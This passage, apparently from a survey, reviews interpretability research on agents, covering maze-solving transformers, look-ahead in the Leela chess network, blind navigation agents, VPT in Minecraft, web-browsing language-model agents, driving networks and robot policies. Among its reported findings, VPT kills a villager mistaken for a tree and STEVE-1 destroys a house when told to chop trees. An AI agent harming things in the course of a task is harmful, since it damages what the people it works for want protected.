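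The table also shows a problem with symbolic inputs. The game's designers numbered the objects arbitrarily, and the number for an obstacle is three quarters of the number for the goal, so the network receives similar inputs for the two. Early versions of the network avoided the goal as well as the obstacles, probably for this reason. Someone who saw only the behaviour might have concluded that the agent had learned the wrong objective.

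The researcher presented this work as a proof of concept, not as rigorous evidence, and had tuned the training to make the network easy to interpret. The analysis only partly explains the agent's tendency to circle the grid clockwise. Because the requested reward is an input to the network, this network is also a poor test of whether the methods can uncover a goal that nobody specified.

### Mazes written as lists of connections

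*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) represents each maze as a list of pairs of neighbouring squares with an open passage between them, instead of as a picture. The pairs are in random order and are followed by the start, the target and the solution, square by square. Each square has its own token, and the tokens themselves don't indicate which squares are close together.

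The researchers describe the task as offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from recordings, but the networks receive no reward and only learn to predict the next token of correct solutions. Linear probes could still reconstruct the walls of whole mazes from the running state of a single token, the one that marks the beginning of the path. The researchers also found "adjacency heads", which attend to the squares one step away along an open passage.

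All of this evidence is correlational, and the network's behaviour gives some reason for caution. The network with the best probe results reached the target in 99.2% of new 6 by 6 mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths avoided crossing walls, so representing a wall's position evidently did not always prevent the network from crossing it.

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) added the missing interventions in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They trained two networks, Stan and Terry, with about 19 million parameters each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes respectively. The networks differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the sequence. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, and Terry uses a formula based on rotations.

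Semicolons separate the connections in the list. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to one or both of the squares just before it. These heads apparently gather the two ends of a connection in one place. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's heads specialises in the white squares and another in the black ones. This is efficient because neighbouring squares always have opposite colours.

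The team then trained an SAE on the running states after the first layer. To find which features represented each connection, they trained decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests, to predict from the features whether a connection was present. One feature was nearly always enough in Terry, but in Stan it took two, one specific to the connection and one that appeared at any semicolon. When the researchers patched the attention heads, the matching SAE features changed, so two separate methods had led to the same structure.

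Spies and colleagues edited the maze inside the network by switching a connection's feature on at every semicolon, or setting it to zero, and checked whether the path changed as it would in the altered maze. They tested each connection in 200 mazes. Adding connections generally worked better than removing them, the opposite of what happened with the cheese vector. They suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a passage exists than on signs that it doesn't. Another possibility is that the original squares remain in the input, so later layers can recover a connection after its feature is set to zero.

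In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, and removing one never did. The removals failed because the test mazes had to contain an extra connection, which made the list longer than any Stan had trained on. Stan can't solve such mazes. But when the researchers added the extra connection by switching on its feature, Stan could sometimes use it. The network's internal map therefore works for some mazes that its input stage can't handle.

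Spies and colleagues conclude that SAEs are generally better than linear probes at isolating such features. They base this partly on failed edits with probes in the earlier project, which used different networks, so the comparison is indirect.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search, which still plays very strongly. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It receives no image, but it has one token for each of the 64 squares, so each square has its own place in the network, as in the Sokoban agent's memory. It learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela.

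The researchers wanted to know whether the choice of move by Leela, a chess network, depends on the moves it would make later. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, Leela moves a knight to g6, the opponent's pawn takes it, and Leela moves a rook to h4, which gives checkmate.

To create pairs of boards for activation patching, the researchers made many small random changes to each puzzle, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Such changes should have little effect on simple rules of thumb, so the patching should mainly reveal more sophisticated computation. The researchers then copied Leela's running state for one square at a time from its run on the changed board into its run on the original.

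The measure was the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives that move. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination square reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the 61 other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. Leela's choice of first move thus depends heavily on a square that matters only two moves later.

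One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set the weight for this connection to zero, changing one of about 1.5 million attention weights. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Ablating all 4,095 other weights in the same head had a much smaller effect.

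The form of this head also suggested a probe. Given the first move's destination $t_1$, the probability that the third move lands on square $y$ is

$$
\Pr(t_3=y\mid t_1)=\operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}+c\big),
$$

where $h$ is a square's running state and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The probe named the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

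The researchers acknowledge that these puzzles are far from typical positions. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves share a square and found that the head in layer 12 matters most when the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Looking only at average effects would have hidden this difference.

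Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although probes for the seventh were not very accurate. In tests on 609 positions with two roughly equal lines of play, patching the third square of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which suggests that the network compares alternatives. Cruz cautions that the results could reflect either true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Others doubt that the network searches at all. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* is one reply to Jenner and colleagues.

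### When look-ahead finds the answer and the network plays something else

While Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solves, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a group that it gets wrong in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, which feeds the states from an intermediate layer straight into the output stage, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. The same selection criteria yield 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves, so these "forgotten" puzzles are common.

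Leela still looked ahead in the puzzles it failed to solve. The third move's square had an unusually large influence, the head in layer 12 still carried information back from it, and probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Someone who assumed that this mechanism determines the move would have wrongly predicted that Leela would solve these puzzles.

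The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela replaced it with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They computed a steering vector that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats and applied it in layer 13, shortly before the final output. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. Random vectors had a much smaller effect.

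This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But the edit does more than uncover suppressed answers, since it also produced solutions to 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold play helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with look-ahead.

The training objective didn't cause the forgetting either. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. The network apparently learned a preference that suits ordinary games and applied it to these puzzles, where it doesn't fit.

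### Navigating without sight

The chess and maze transformers learned from examples, but *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) studies agents trained by reinforcement learning to cross virtual copies of real houses without seeing anything. At each step, an agent receives the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop. Its memory is an ordinary LSTM with no map-like layout, and it is rewarded only for getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

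In houses they had never encountered, the agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1% of attempts. Their path efficiency, which counts failed attempts as zero, was 62.9%. A simple rule of moving towards the goal and following any wall in the way scored 46%, even though the researchers specified which way to turn at every wall.

Without an image, the researchers had to choose what to look for, and they chose collisions because the agents tended to follow walls. The agents have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had led to a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers reached 96%. The researchers compare these results with 50% for random guessing, but always guessing the more common outcome would be a stricter baseline.

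Next, they trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, limited to the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the overlap between predicted and real free space by the total area that either covers. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. The plans were rough, but they often included places the agent had not touched. For instance, when an agent had followed one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues point out that part of this must come from what the decoder had learned about how houses look.

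To test whether this information is useful, the researchers gave the memory of an agent that had just reached its goal to a second agent at the starting point. The second agent took shortcuts and reached a path efficiency of 85.0%, and it did equally well on the way back from the goal to the start. With an empty memory or one from an untrained agent, it scored about 13 points lower. These controls are a fairer comparison than the first agent's 62.9%, because the second agent did better than that even with an empty memory.

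The transplant shows that the memory contains information that another agent can use to navigate. It doesn't show that the first agent uses a map, because the researchers trained the second agent to use such memories. They also limited how far back the first agent's memory reached, and its performance improved as they raised the limit to about 1,000 steps. The first agent therefore relies on events from long ago. A more specific test would be to write a false wall into the memory and see whether the agent walks around it, but no part of this memory corresponds to a particular place.

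The agents also retained less about detours than about the rest of their route, so their maps depend on the task. The team found no convincing evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera. They suspect that sighted agents can use easier strategies and so don't need to build a map. A method that recovers a map from a blind agent may therefore run without errors on a sighted one but find no map, because the sighted agent may not have built one.

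### Bodies and game states

Researchers often use methods from neuroscience to analyse agents that control a body, which receive inputs such as joint positions. In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated rodent on four tasks and compared the network's activity with its movements and goals. Some activity reflected the strategy for a particular task, while some reflected movements used in all four. A probe meant to find a goal in such a network could therefore detect the movement that usually accompanies the goal instead. Comparing several tasks helps to separate the two.

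Walking and running are repetitive, so researchers can also search for repeating patterns in agents that control movement. *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) looks for distinct phases of movement in policies that turn a list of body measurements directly into continuous movements, using several simulated environments. Like the search for cycles in recurrent memories, this analysis does not require input with a spatial layout.

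Probes for future events can serve a similar purpose in complex games. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team strategy game Dota 2 in April 2019, receives the game state as numbers. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained a model to predict the agent's upcoming subgoals from its hidden states. They report evidence that the agent planned for subgoals minutes before carrying them out. But as with the foraging agents' future positions, those subgoals may be easy to predict from the current situation alone.

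### Language models that act through text

A language-model agent receives a written description of its situation and writes its next action. The model has usually learned most of what it knows from text, not from acting in the environment. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* studies one such agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it carries out tasks on live websites. At each step, the agent receives a list of actions available on the page and has to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 recorded actions, it chose something not on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that the page didn't offer, although it could have clicked a link labelled "Shop".

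Linear probes detected invented actions fairly well. Before the model had written anything, a probe on the last token of its instructions scored a randomly chosen invented action higher than a randomly chosen valid one about 80% of the time. The researchers then took a probe from a slightly later point, where the model begins to specify the page element, and used its weights as a steering vector. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. At these rates, 1,000 actions would include about 96 invented ones instead of 326.

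The team was much less successful at finding the parts of the network responsible. The best combination of amplified attention heads and weakened feed-forward blocks corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions. Another combination corrected 5.9% but spoiled 27.6% of the valid ones. Strengthening a single feed-forward block could make the agent fail, but the agent then produced meaningless characters rather than plausible inventions such as a search box. An intervention that causes errors may therefore reveal little about the errors that occur naturally.

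Activation patching was harder than in the maze because the valid and invented actions came from different tasks, pages and histories. When the researchers tried to create matching pairs by deleting the chosen action from the list, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the two runs were no longer comparable. Adding random noise to the list of actions showed that the list matters. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could copy it from its history, so the relevant part of the input varied from case to case.

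An SAE that others had trained on ordinary text did not help, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly seemed unrelated to the behaviour. Training an SAE on the model's activity during the task might work better. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, did this for a smaller Qwen model at successive stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. Adding these features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 17.5%. However, that model only answered questions and did not act in a changing environment.

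The successful probe for the web agent was also sensitive to how the actions were written. The researchers switched the list of actions from JSON, a common data format, to a numbered list, but kept the actions the same. The probe became much less accurate and the steering vector lost much of its effect, even on pages the probe had seen in training.

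## What happens when the agent sees the world in first person?

A single change of format made the web agent's probe much less accurate. With a first-person camera, the format of the scene changes at almost every step. A tree covers different pixels each time the agent walks or turns, and it may be out of view when it matters most. In the maze, the cheese stays in the same pixels until the mouse reaches it.

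### Why a fixed edit loses its target

Suppose an agent has a 16 by 16 grid of activations, like the maze agent's channel 55, but sees through a camera at eye level with a 90-degree field of view. A tree of height $H$ stands $Z$ metres ahead and $X$ metres to the right. In an ordinary camera image, the tree's distance from the middle column, $u$, and its height in the grid, $h$, are

$$
u=\frac{8X}{Z},\qquad h=\frac{8H}{Z},
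$$

both measured in cells. The 8 is half the width of the grid, which is the right factor for a 90-degree view. Here is what happens to a 4-metre tree that starts 8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right:

| What the agent does | Tree's distance from the middle column | Tree's height |
|---|---|---|
| Stands at the starting point | 2.0 cells right | 4.0 cells |
| Walks 4 metres forward | 4.0 cells right | 8.0 cells |
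| Then turns 45 degrees right | 2.7 cells left | 7.5 cells |
| Then turns another 45 degrees right | Out of view | – |

Mini and colleagues could redirect the mouse by editing one activation because each activation corresponds to a fixed place. In the first-person grid, activations instead correspond to directions from the agent. An edit that means "tree two cells to the right" matches the real tree only at the start. If the agent turns right to face a false tree, the edit still places the tree to its right, so the agent may keep turning.

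A steering vector for a whole layer has the same problem. The cheese vector worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which is a little over one cell of the grid. If the same limit applied to a first-person network, a "tree vector" computed at the start would stop matching after the agent had walked about three metres, even ignoring the change in the tree's apparent size.

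A researcher can get around this in two ways. One is to recalculate the edit at every step from the positions of the agent and the tree, which a game can supply but a real robot has to estimate. The other is to edit a later layer, where the network has merged the picture into a single list of numbers. An edit there doesn't need to line up with the image, but it is better suited to representing "there is a tree" or "attack" than to representing where the tree is.

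Objects that leave the view are a separate problem. If an agent turns back for a tree it passed earlier, it must remember where the tree was. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) studies this problem in mazes without a camera view, so nothing grows or shrinks with distance. Its recurrent agent sees only a 3 by 3 area of a 10 by 10 maze at a time and has to build up information as it moves. The study reports that the agent develops a compact internal model of its surroundings, based on causal tests as well as on what the memory represents.

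### A small agent that chops wood

EleutherAI, a research group best known for open language models, analysed a much simpler first-person agent. It chops wood in Minetest, an open-source engine for block worlds like Minecraft's. Standard reinforcement learning failed at first because an agent that acts at random hardly ever breaks any wood. So the team made the agent dig constantly, limited it to a few camera and movement actions, and added rewards for jumping, having a tree in view and being near one.

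The network has three convolutional layers and receives small greyscale pictures of the current view and a few earlier ones. The team first took an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make the network more likely to turn left or right. The noisy results suggested that the network responds to something left of the middle when it turns left and to things near the edges when it turns right. EleutherAI calls this "very flimsy evidence", but it led to the hypothesis that trees look rough and the network turns towards whichever side of the picture looks rougher.

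The team then tested the network on screenshots from the game. When they mirrored a screenshot, the network's preferred turn switched sides, and this held for several types of tree and background. Trees are usually darker than their surroundings, but the network also turned towards them at night, when they are brighter. This suggests that it was not merely turning towards the darker side.

The night test shows that the network isn't using a simple brightness rule. It doesn't show whether the network recognises trees or just rough textures. Testing it on a picture of a rough-looking rock might have settled that. EleutherAI gives no success rates for these tests. The result is still plausible, because the team had directly rewarded the agent for keeping trees in view.

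The network's first layer detects edges, light and darkness. In the second layer, most features respond to the brightness of a patch, and a large group matches nothing the team could recognise. One neuron detects trees fairly consistently. The third layer is similar and also has a tree detector. The team computed the gradient of the turning probability with respect to this third-layer neuron and found a strong effect in the expected direction, but did not ablate or edit the neuron.

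These detectors are the nearest equivalent to the maze agent's cheese channels. The moving camera causes few problems here because the agent only needs to know which side of the picture the tree is on, and convolution preserves that. But EleutherAI reports "diminishing returns" from studying the network further and never fully understood it. The agent sometimes leaves the bottom log of a tree in place so that it can climb on top and reach more wood, and the analysis doesn't explain how. The team adds that the simple turning rule would have been much harder to understand without knowing the game and what the agent was trained to do.

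### What VPT attends to

VPT (Video PreTraining) is a far more capable agent that plays Minecraft itself. It has 250 million parameters and combines a convolutional network with a transformer. OpenAI first trained it to imitate 70,000 hours of human play from video, using another network's predictions of the players' actions. OpenAI then fine-tuned the agent by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes many steps, starting with chopping down a tree. The agent sees only the game's picture and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It makes an iron pickaxe in about 80% of episodes and a diamond one in 2%.

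In an early analysis, *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that control particular actions. VPT has 64 heads, 16 in each of four layers. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time. Doing this to head 0.9 (head 9 in layer 0) clearly changed the network's score for attacking, the action it uses to chop and mine. But the agent still completed its tasks about as well as before, so they had not found a head that the agent needs.

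Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked in *Interpretability in Action* how VPT keeps track of a task that takes 3 to 10 minutes when its transformer can attend to only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. They plotted how strongly each head attended to each of those frames over an episode. Together, the heads always attended to the last three or four frames, and also to some key earlier frames, including the moment a block broke and the message that appears after making a stone pickaxe.

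The researchers speculate that recent frames show the immediate situation and key frames indicate which stage of the task the agent has reached. When they reset the agent's memory at every step, the agent barely managed to chop a single log and never crafted anything. This shows that the agent needs its memory, but not that it needs the key frames in particular. Removing only those frames would be a better test of that.

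Attention patterns can also have little to do with what is in the picture. One head in VPT mostly attended to every fourth frame, and it kept doing so when Jucys and colleagues showed the agent the same picture 1,000 times. They also tried inserting a single picture of the inventory screen at step 50. One head then focused on that frame for most of the time it stayed in memory, but in the long run the agent's action probabilities changed by only about 0.1%.

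### Why thousands of ablations did so little

The same agent can behave very differently in the same situation, because it picks its actions at random according to their probabilities. In one test, VPT started with enough logs to make a crafting table, but threw them away and went to chop more. This did not happen again for over 500 episodes. Since one episode takes about 15 minutes of processor time, measuring how every ablation changes the agent's behaviour would take a very long time.

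Jucys and colleagues therefore recorded a single 15-second episode and replayed its 300 frames to make the action probabilities repeatable. Each attention head outputs 128 numbers per frame. The team set each number to zero in turn, which took 128 × 16 × 4 = 8,192 ablations per frame, or about 2.5 million for the episode. In layer 0, the most influential outputs belonged to head 0.9, which agrees with the earlier study. But the ablations only had a meaningful effect when the agent was uncertain, and changed almost nothing when the probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%.

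Part of this comes from how the network converts its score for attacking into a probability. Lowering the score by 1 reduces a probability of 50% to 27%, but reduces one of 99.99% only to 99.97%. An ablation could therefore have the same effect inside the network in both cases but appear important only in the first.

Jucys and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully explain the result, because they found almost the same pattern when they measured changes in log probability. But log probability also barely changes when the probability is close to 100%. When the probability was close to 0%, where log probability is still sensitive, they did see some effect early in the episode. Log odds, which Jenner and colleagues used for the chess network, would have been a better measure because they don't flatten out at either end. The finding is therefore a sound description of what the agent is likely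 to do, but it doesn't show that the network's internal computation is unaffected.

### The villager under the leaves

The best-known result from this work is a failure. When Jucys and colleagues put a brown-clothed Minecraft villager under a tree's leaves in place of the trunk, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches, in roughly 30% of episodes.

The researchers discovered this by testing a guess, not by examining the network's internals. They knew that image-recognition networks often identify objects by features that tend to accompany them, such as the background, and guessed that VPT might do the same with trees. They first looked for villagers who happened to be standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked them, but the villagers ran away and VPT stopped attacking. The researchers then used invisible barriers to keep a villager in place.

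The network's internals offered some support only afterwards. A picture that combined many feature maps from the fifth convolutional layer showed no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. Saliency maps suggested that from a distance VPT responds more to a tree's leaves than to its trunk, which would help explain the mistake. But when VPT had a choice between a real tree and the villager under leaves, the real tree was slightly more salient. Probably no one could have predicted the attacks from these pictures alone.

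Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but it could also be a perceptual error, in which the agent is still trying to collect wood and mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. The attacks alone don't show which explanation is right. The maze agent's cheese channels raised the same ambiguity between a goal and a belief.

The researchers also tried a simple safeguard. In front of a real tree, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, so they blocked the attack action whenever its probability was below 99%. The agent left the villager alone and stopped swinging at the air. It still chopped down a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through the grass because the threshold also blocked attacks it needed. The test was preliminary and applied a rule to the network's output, so it reveals little about which part of the network to repair.

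### Steering VPT with a tree and a field

The study's appendix describes a more direct test of the method that worked in the maze. Jucys and colleagues recorded VPT's activations while it was facing a tree and again in an open field, and used the difference as a steering vector. They tried multiplying the vector by values between 1 and 10, and 3 worked best. Adding the vector at that strength made the agent keep punching even when there were no trees around, and subtracting it made the agent fail to punch a tree right in front of it. Adding the vector also made the agent unable to do some things it could do before.

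The researchers edited the first fully connected layer in the transformer, which comes after the convolutional network. This probably helped, because the vector at that layer doesn't need to line up with a tree's position in the picture. But it also makes the vector's meaning less clear. The agent punched thin air, as one would expect if the vector encoded "attack" rather than "tree", and the two pictures differ both in whether there is a tree and in whether the agent would attack. They also differ in other ways, because one shows a field without trees rather than the same scene with one tree removed.

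The cheese vector came from two almost identical pictures, and its effect was specific enough to resemble removing the cheese. The VPT vector is a cruder tool that turns one action up or down. Jucys and colleagues show video examples but don't report success rates or a comparison with random vectors, so the damage to the agent's other abilities could come from any large disturbance.

They compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat" because all these results come from one trained version of VPT. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, an agent built on VPT that follows written instructions. When they told it to chop trees in a village, it spent several minutes destroying a house.

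### Finding the target in an indoor agent's memory

Indoor simulators make some of these experiments easier because they record every object's exact position. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) used these records to label the memories of agents trained by reinforcement learning in simulated rooms. One type of agent had to find a named object, such as a bowl, and the other had to reach given coordinates. Both types had a recurrent memory of 512 units with no map-like layout.

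The team moved every agent along the same routes, which a person had recorded with deliberate collisions and detours. Agents that navigate well seldom bump into things, so their own routes would have provided few examples of collisions. The researchers then trained decision-tree probes on the agents' memory and ranked the units by how much each contributed to a probe's prediction. In the better of the two object-finding agents, one highly ranked unit was more active when the target was visible, and another when there was an obstacle ahead. The probes also predicted more accurately whether the agent could move to a spot in front of it than to one behind it, as expected for an agent that sees only forwards.

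To check whether these units matter, the researchers fixed some of them at their average values. Fixing just 10 target units reduced the efficiency of the agent's routes much more than fixing 50 random units did. As they fixed more target units, the agent also missed its target more often. Fixing the obstacle units made its routes somewhat less efficient but increased its success rate, perhaps because it explored more. With no units fixed, this agent reached the target in only 45.8% of episodes, so its success rate had room to rise.

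In the coordinate-seeking agents, a unit's label can be misleading. Fixing the 50 units that best predicted the distance from the starting point reduced one agent's success rate almost to zero. But six of those units also encoded the distance to the target, and fixing only those six also caused a drastic drop, so the first result doesn't establish that the agent relies on knowing how far it has come. Probes could also detect obstacles in the memories of agents that had never trained on the task, and fixing the trained agent's obstacle units had almost no effect.

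These agents receive the direction and distance to their goal, so they depend less on what they see. In an extreme case, the blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues studied reached their goals about as often as an agent with a depth camera, although their routes were less efficient.

### Sensitivity and success in instruction-following agents

Developers build newer navigation agents by fine-tuning large image-and-text models to follow instructions such as "go up the stairs and stop by the window". *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) compares four of these agents: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA.

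For 200 decisions, the researchers marked the parts of the picture that a person would consider relevant. They then blurred different parts of the picture and measured how much the agent's planned path changed. Of the 1% of pixels that mattered most, between 48% and 66% were in the marked areas, depending on the agent. Gradient-based saliency did worse, at 42% to 52%. All four agents were therefore sensitive to things the researchers hadn't marked as relevant, though some of these may have been useful to the agents.

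The more surprising result concerns memory. Each agent keeps a selection of earlier pictures, and the researchers blurred an increasing share of them, starting with the oldest. CorrectNav's next action was quite sensitive to this, while AwareVLN's was less so. But when the agents had to complete whole routes, the order was reversed:

| Share of remembered pictures blurred | CorrectNav's success rate | AwareVLN's success rate |
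|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| 90% | 35.8% | 15.7% |

Measurements on single frames, like those from the recorded VPT episode, can't replace letting the agent act, because an agent can change its next move and still recover later, or make nearly the same move each time and gradually go wrong.

Makowski and colleagues also edited DualVLN's activations. They identified neurons whose output pushes the underlying language model towards words such as "left" or "forward", and held them at fixed values. Setting the neurons to favour "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. Favouring "forward" over turning reduced left turns by 19.3%, but right turns by only 0.8%. The neurons influence DualVLN's movement even though it doesn't output these words when it moves. But the effects are uneven and come from only five episodes.

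### Making a robot stop and reason

A second edit by the same team was more successful. AwareVLN can either choose an action immediately or first write out its reasoning. In simulation, it reasoned in 12% of its decisions with its usual camera, but only 3% with a lower, fisheye camera like the one on the team's robot. The researchers subtracted its average activations when it was about to act from those when it was about to reason, and added the difference while it was producing its first output token:

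| Strength of the edit | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with reasoning, steering vector | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Decisions with reasoning, random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

This vector controls what kind of output the agent produces, not its estimate of where something is, so the vector doesn't become outdated when the camera moves. It also worked with the fisheye camera, although the researchers had computed it with the ordinary one.

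They then used the same vector on a real robot, in more than 40 trials across eight scenes. Without steering, the robot succeeded in 37.2% of trials. The team switched on the vector when an operator saw that the robot had taken a wrong turn it would not recover from or was stuck in a loop, and the total success rate rose to 74.4%.

The higher figure includes a second chance after each failure. The team doesn't report how often the robot would have recovered if the operator had let the unedited agent continue or had used a random vector. Some of the improvement may also be due to the operator, who had to recognise the failure. Still, carrying a vector from simulation to a physical robot with a different camera is a stronger test of transfer than anything in the VPT study.

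### Sparse autoencoders in driving networks

In driving, researchers can also approach the problem of matching scenes by editing photographs. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a network that learned from recorded driving. It receives one picture from the front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended direction (left, right or straight on). It then proposes 50 paths and picks one.

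The network gathers information from 1,024 patches of the picture into a single token, and the team trained SAEs on that token. This avoids the moving-image problem because the SAEs' features have no fixed position in the picture. Groups of features that tended to be active together matched the intended direction in 98.3% of scenes. This result is less impressive because the network receives the direction as an input and puts it straight into the token. The groups also separated slow from fast driving, but recent speed is an input as well.

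To find features that depend on the picture, the researchers used an image-editing model to change one thing at a time. When they turned green traffic lights red in one scene, the network's chosen path changed from driving on to stopping, and several SAE features changed too. If those features caused the stop, raising them directly should also make the network brake. Across edits that added red lights, stop signs or pedestrians, raising a feature changed braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. A feature's response to an edit only weakly predicted its effect on braking, with a correlation of 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

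Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, report a larger effect from an edit. They placed an SAE in GTRS, a driving network that rates possible paths separately on qualities such as progress, collision risk and obeying traffic lights. They then zeroed three features that seemed to harm several of these ratings. On a benchmark of recorded scenes, the combined driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Compliance with the drivable area improved most, from 0.746 to 0.875, but progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538 because the edited network drives more cautiously.

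Inserting the SAE had lowered the score from 0.524, so the gain over the original network is smaller than the gain over the network with the SAE. Another of their SAEs, with more features, raised the score to 0.552 without any edits, so small distortions of the activations can evidently help this network by accident. The researchers don't report what happens when they remove three random features, which would show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right ones.

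Neither driving study let the network control a car and respond to the consequences of its own choices. The results with blurred memories make this a serious limitation, because an edit that improves a single planned path may not improve a whole journey.

Motzkus and Bernhard also found a possible failure by looking inside the network, which the VPT researchers had not managed to do. Features that respond to a car ahead also influence the rating for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars in front often stop at red lights. A test like the one with the villager would be to show the network a red light with no car in front, or a stopped car with no traffic light, and see whether it misjudges the situation. They did not run this test, and their benchmark is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the network already scores 0.9987 out of 1 for obeying traffic lights.

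## How do several kinds of input combine inside a robot policy?

The driving networks combined a camera picture with two simple inputs, the car's recent motion and its intended direction. A vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a robot arm usually receives pictures from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, a written instruction such as "put the soup in the basket", and measurements of the arm's position. If the arm reaches for the soup, the model may be following the instruction, ignoring it and choosing the soup because it is the obvious thing to pick up, or repeating a movement that worked in similar scenes, regardless of where the soup is now.

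### The parts of a VLA

Many recent VLAs have two main parts, a backbone and an action expert. The backbone is a large transformer that already handles images and text, and it turns the pictures and the instruction into tokens. The action expert is a smaller transformer whose tokens represent future movements. It outputs a chunk, a sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the policy receives new images of the scene. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, can predict 50 movements at a time. Each movement consists of seven numbers that specify how to shift the hand, rotate it, and open or close the gripper.

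Many action experts produce these numbers by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. In training, the algorithm mixes a demonstrated chunk $a$ with noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and the network learns to predict the difference between them:

$$
x_\tau=(1-\tau)a+\tau\epsilon,\qquad \text{minimise } \|v(x_\tau,\tau,o)-(\epsilon-a)\|_2^2.
$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of noise in the mixture, $o$ stands for the images, instruction and body measurements, and $v$ is the network's prediction, called the velocity. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and subtracts a fraction of the predicted velocity at each step. Suppose one number in the chunk should be 3 and the noise happens to be −1. The correct velocity is the noise minus the target, −1 − 3 = −4. If the policy takes ten steps and subtracts a tenth of this velocity each time, it adds 0.4 per step and arrives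 at 3.

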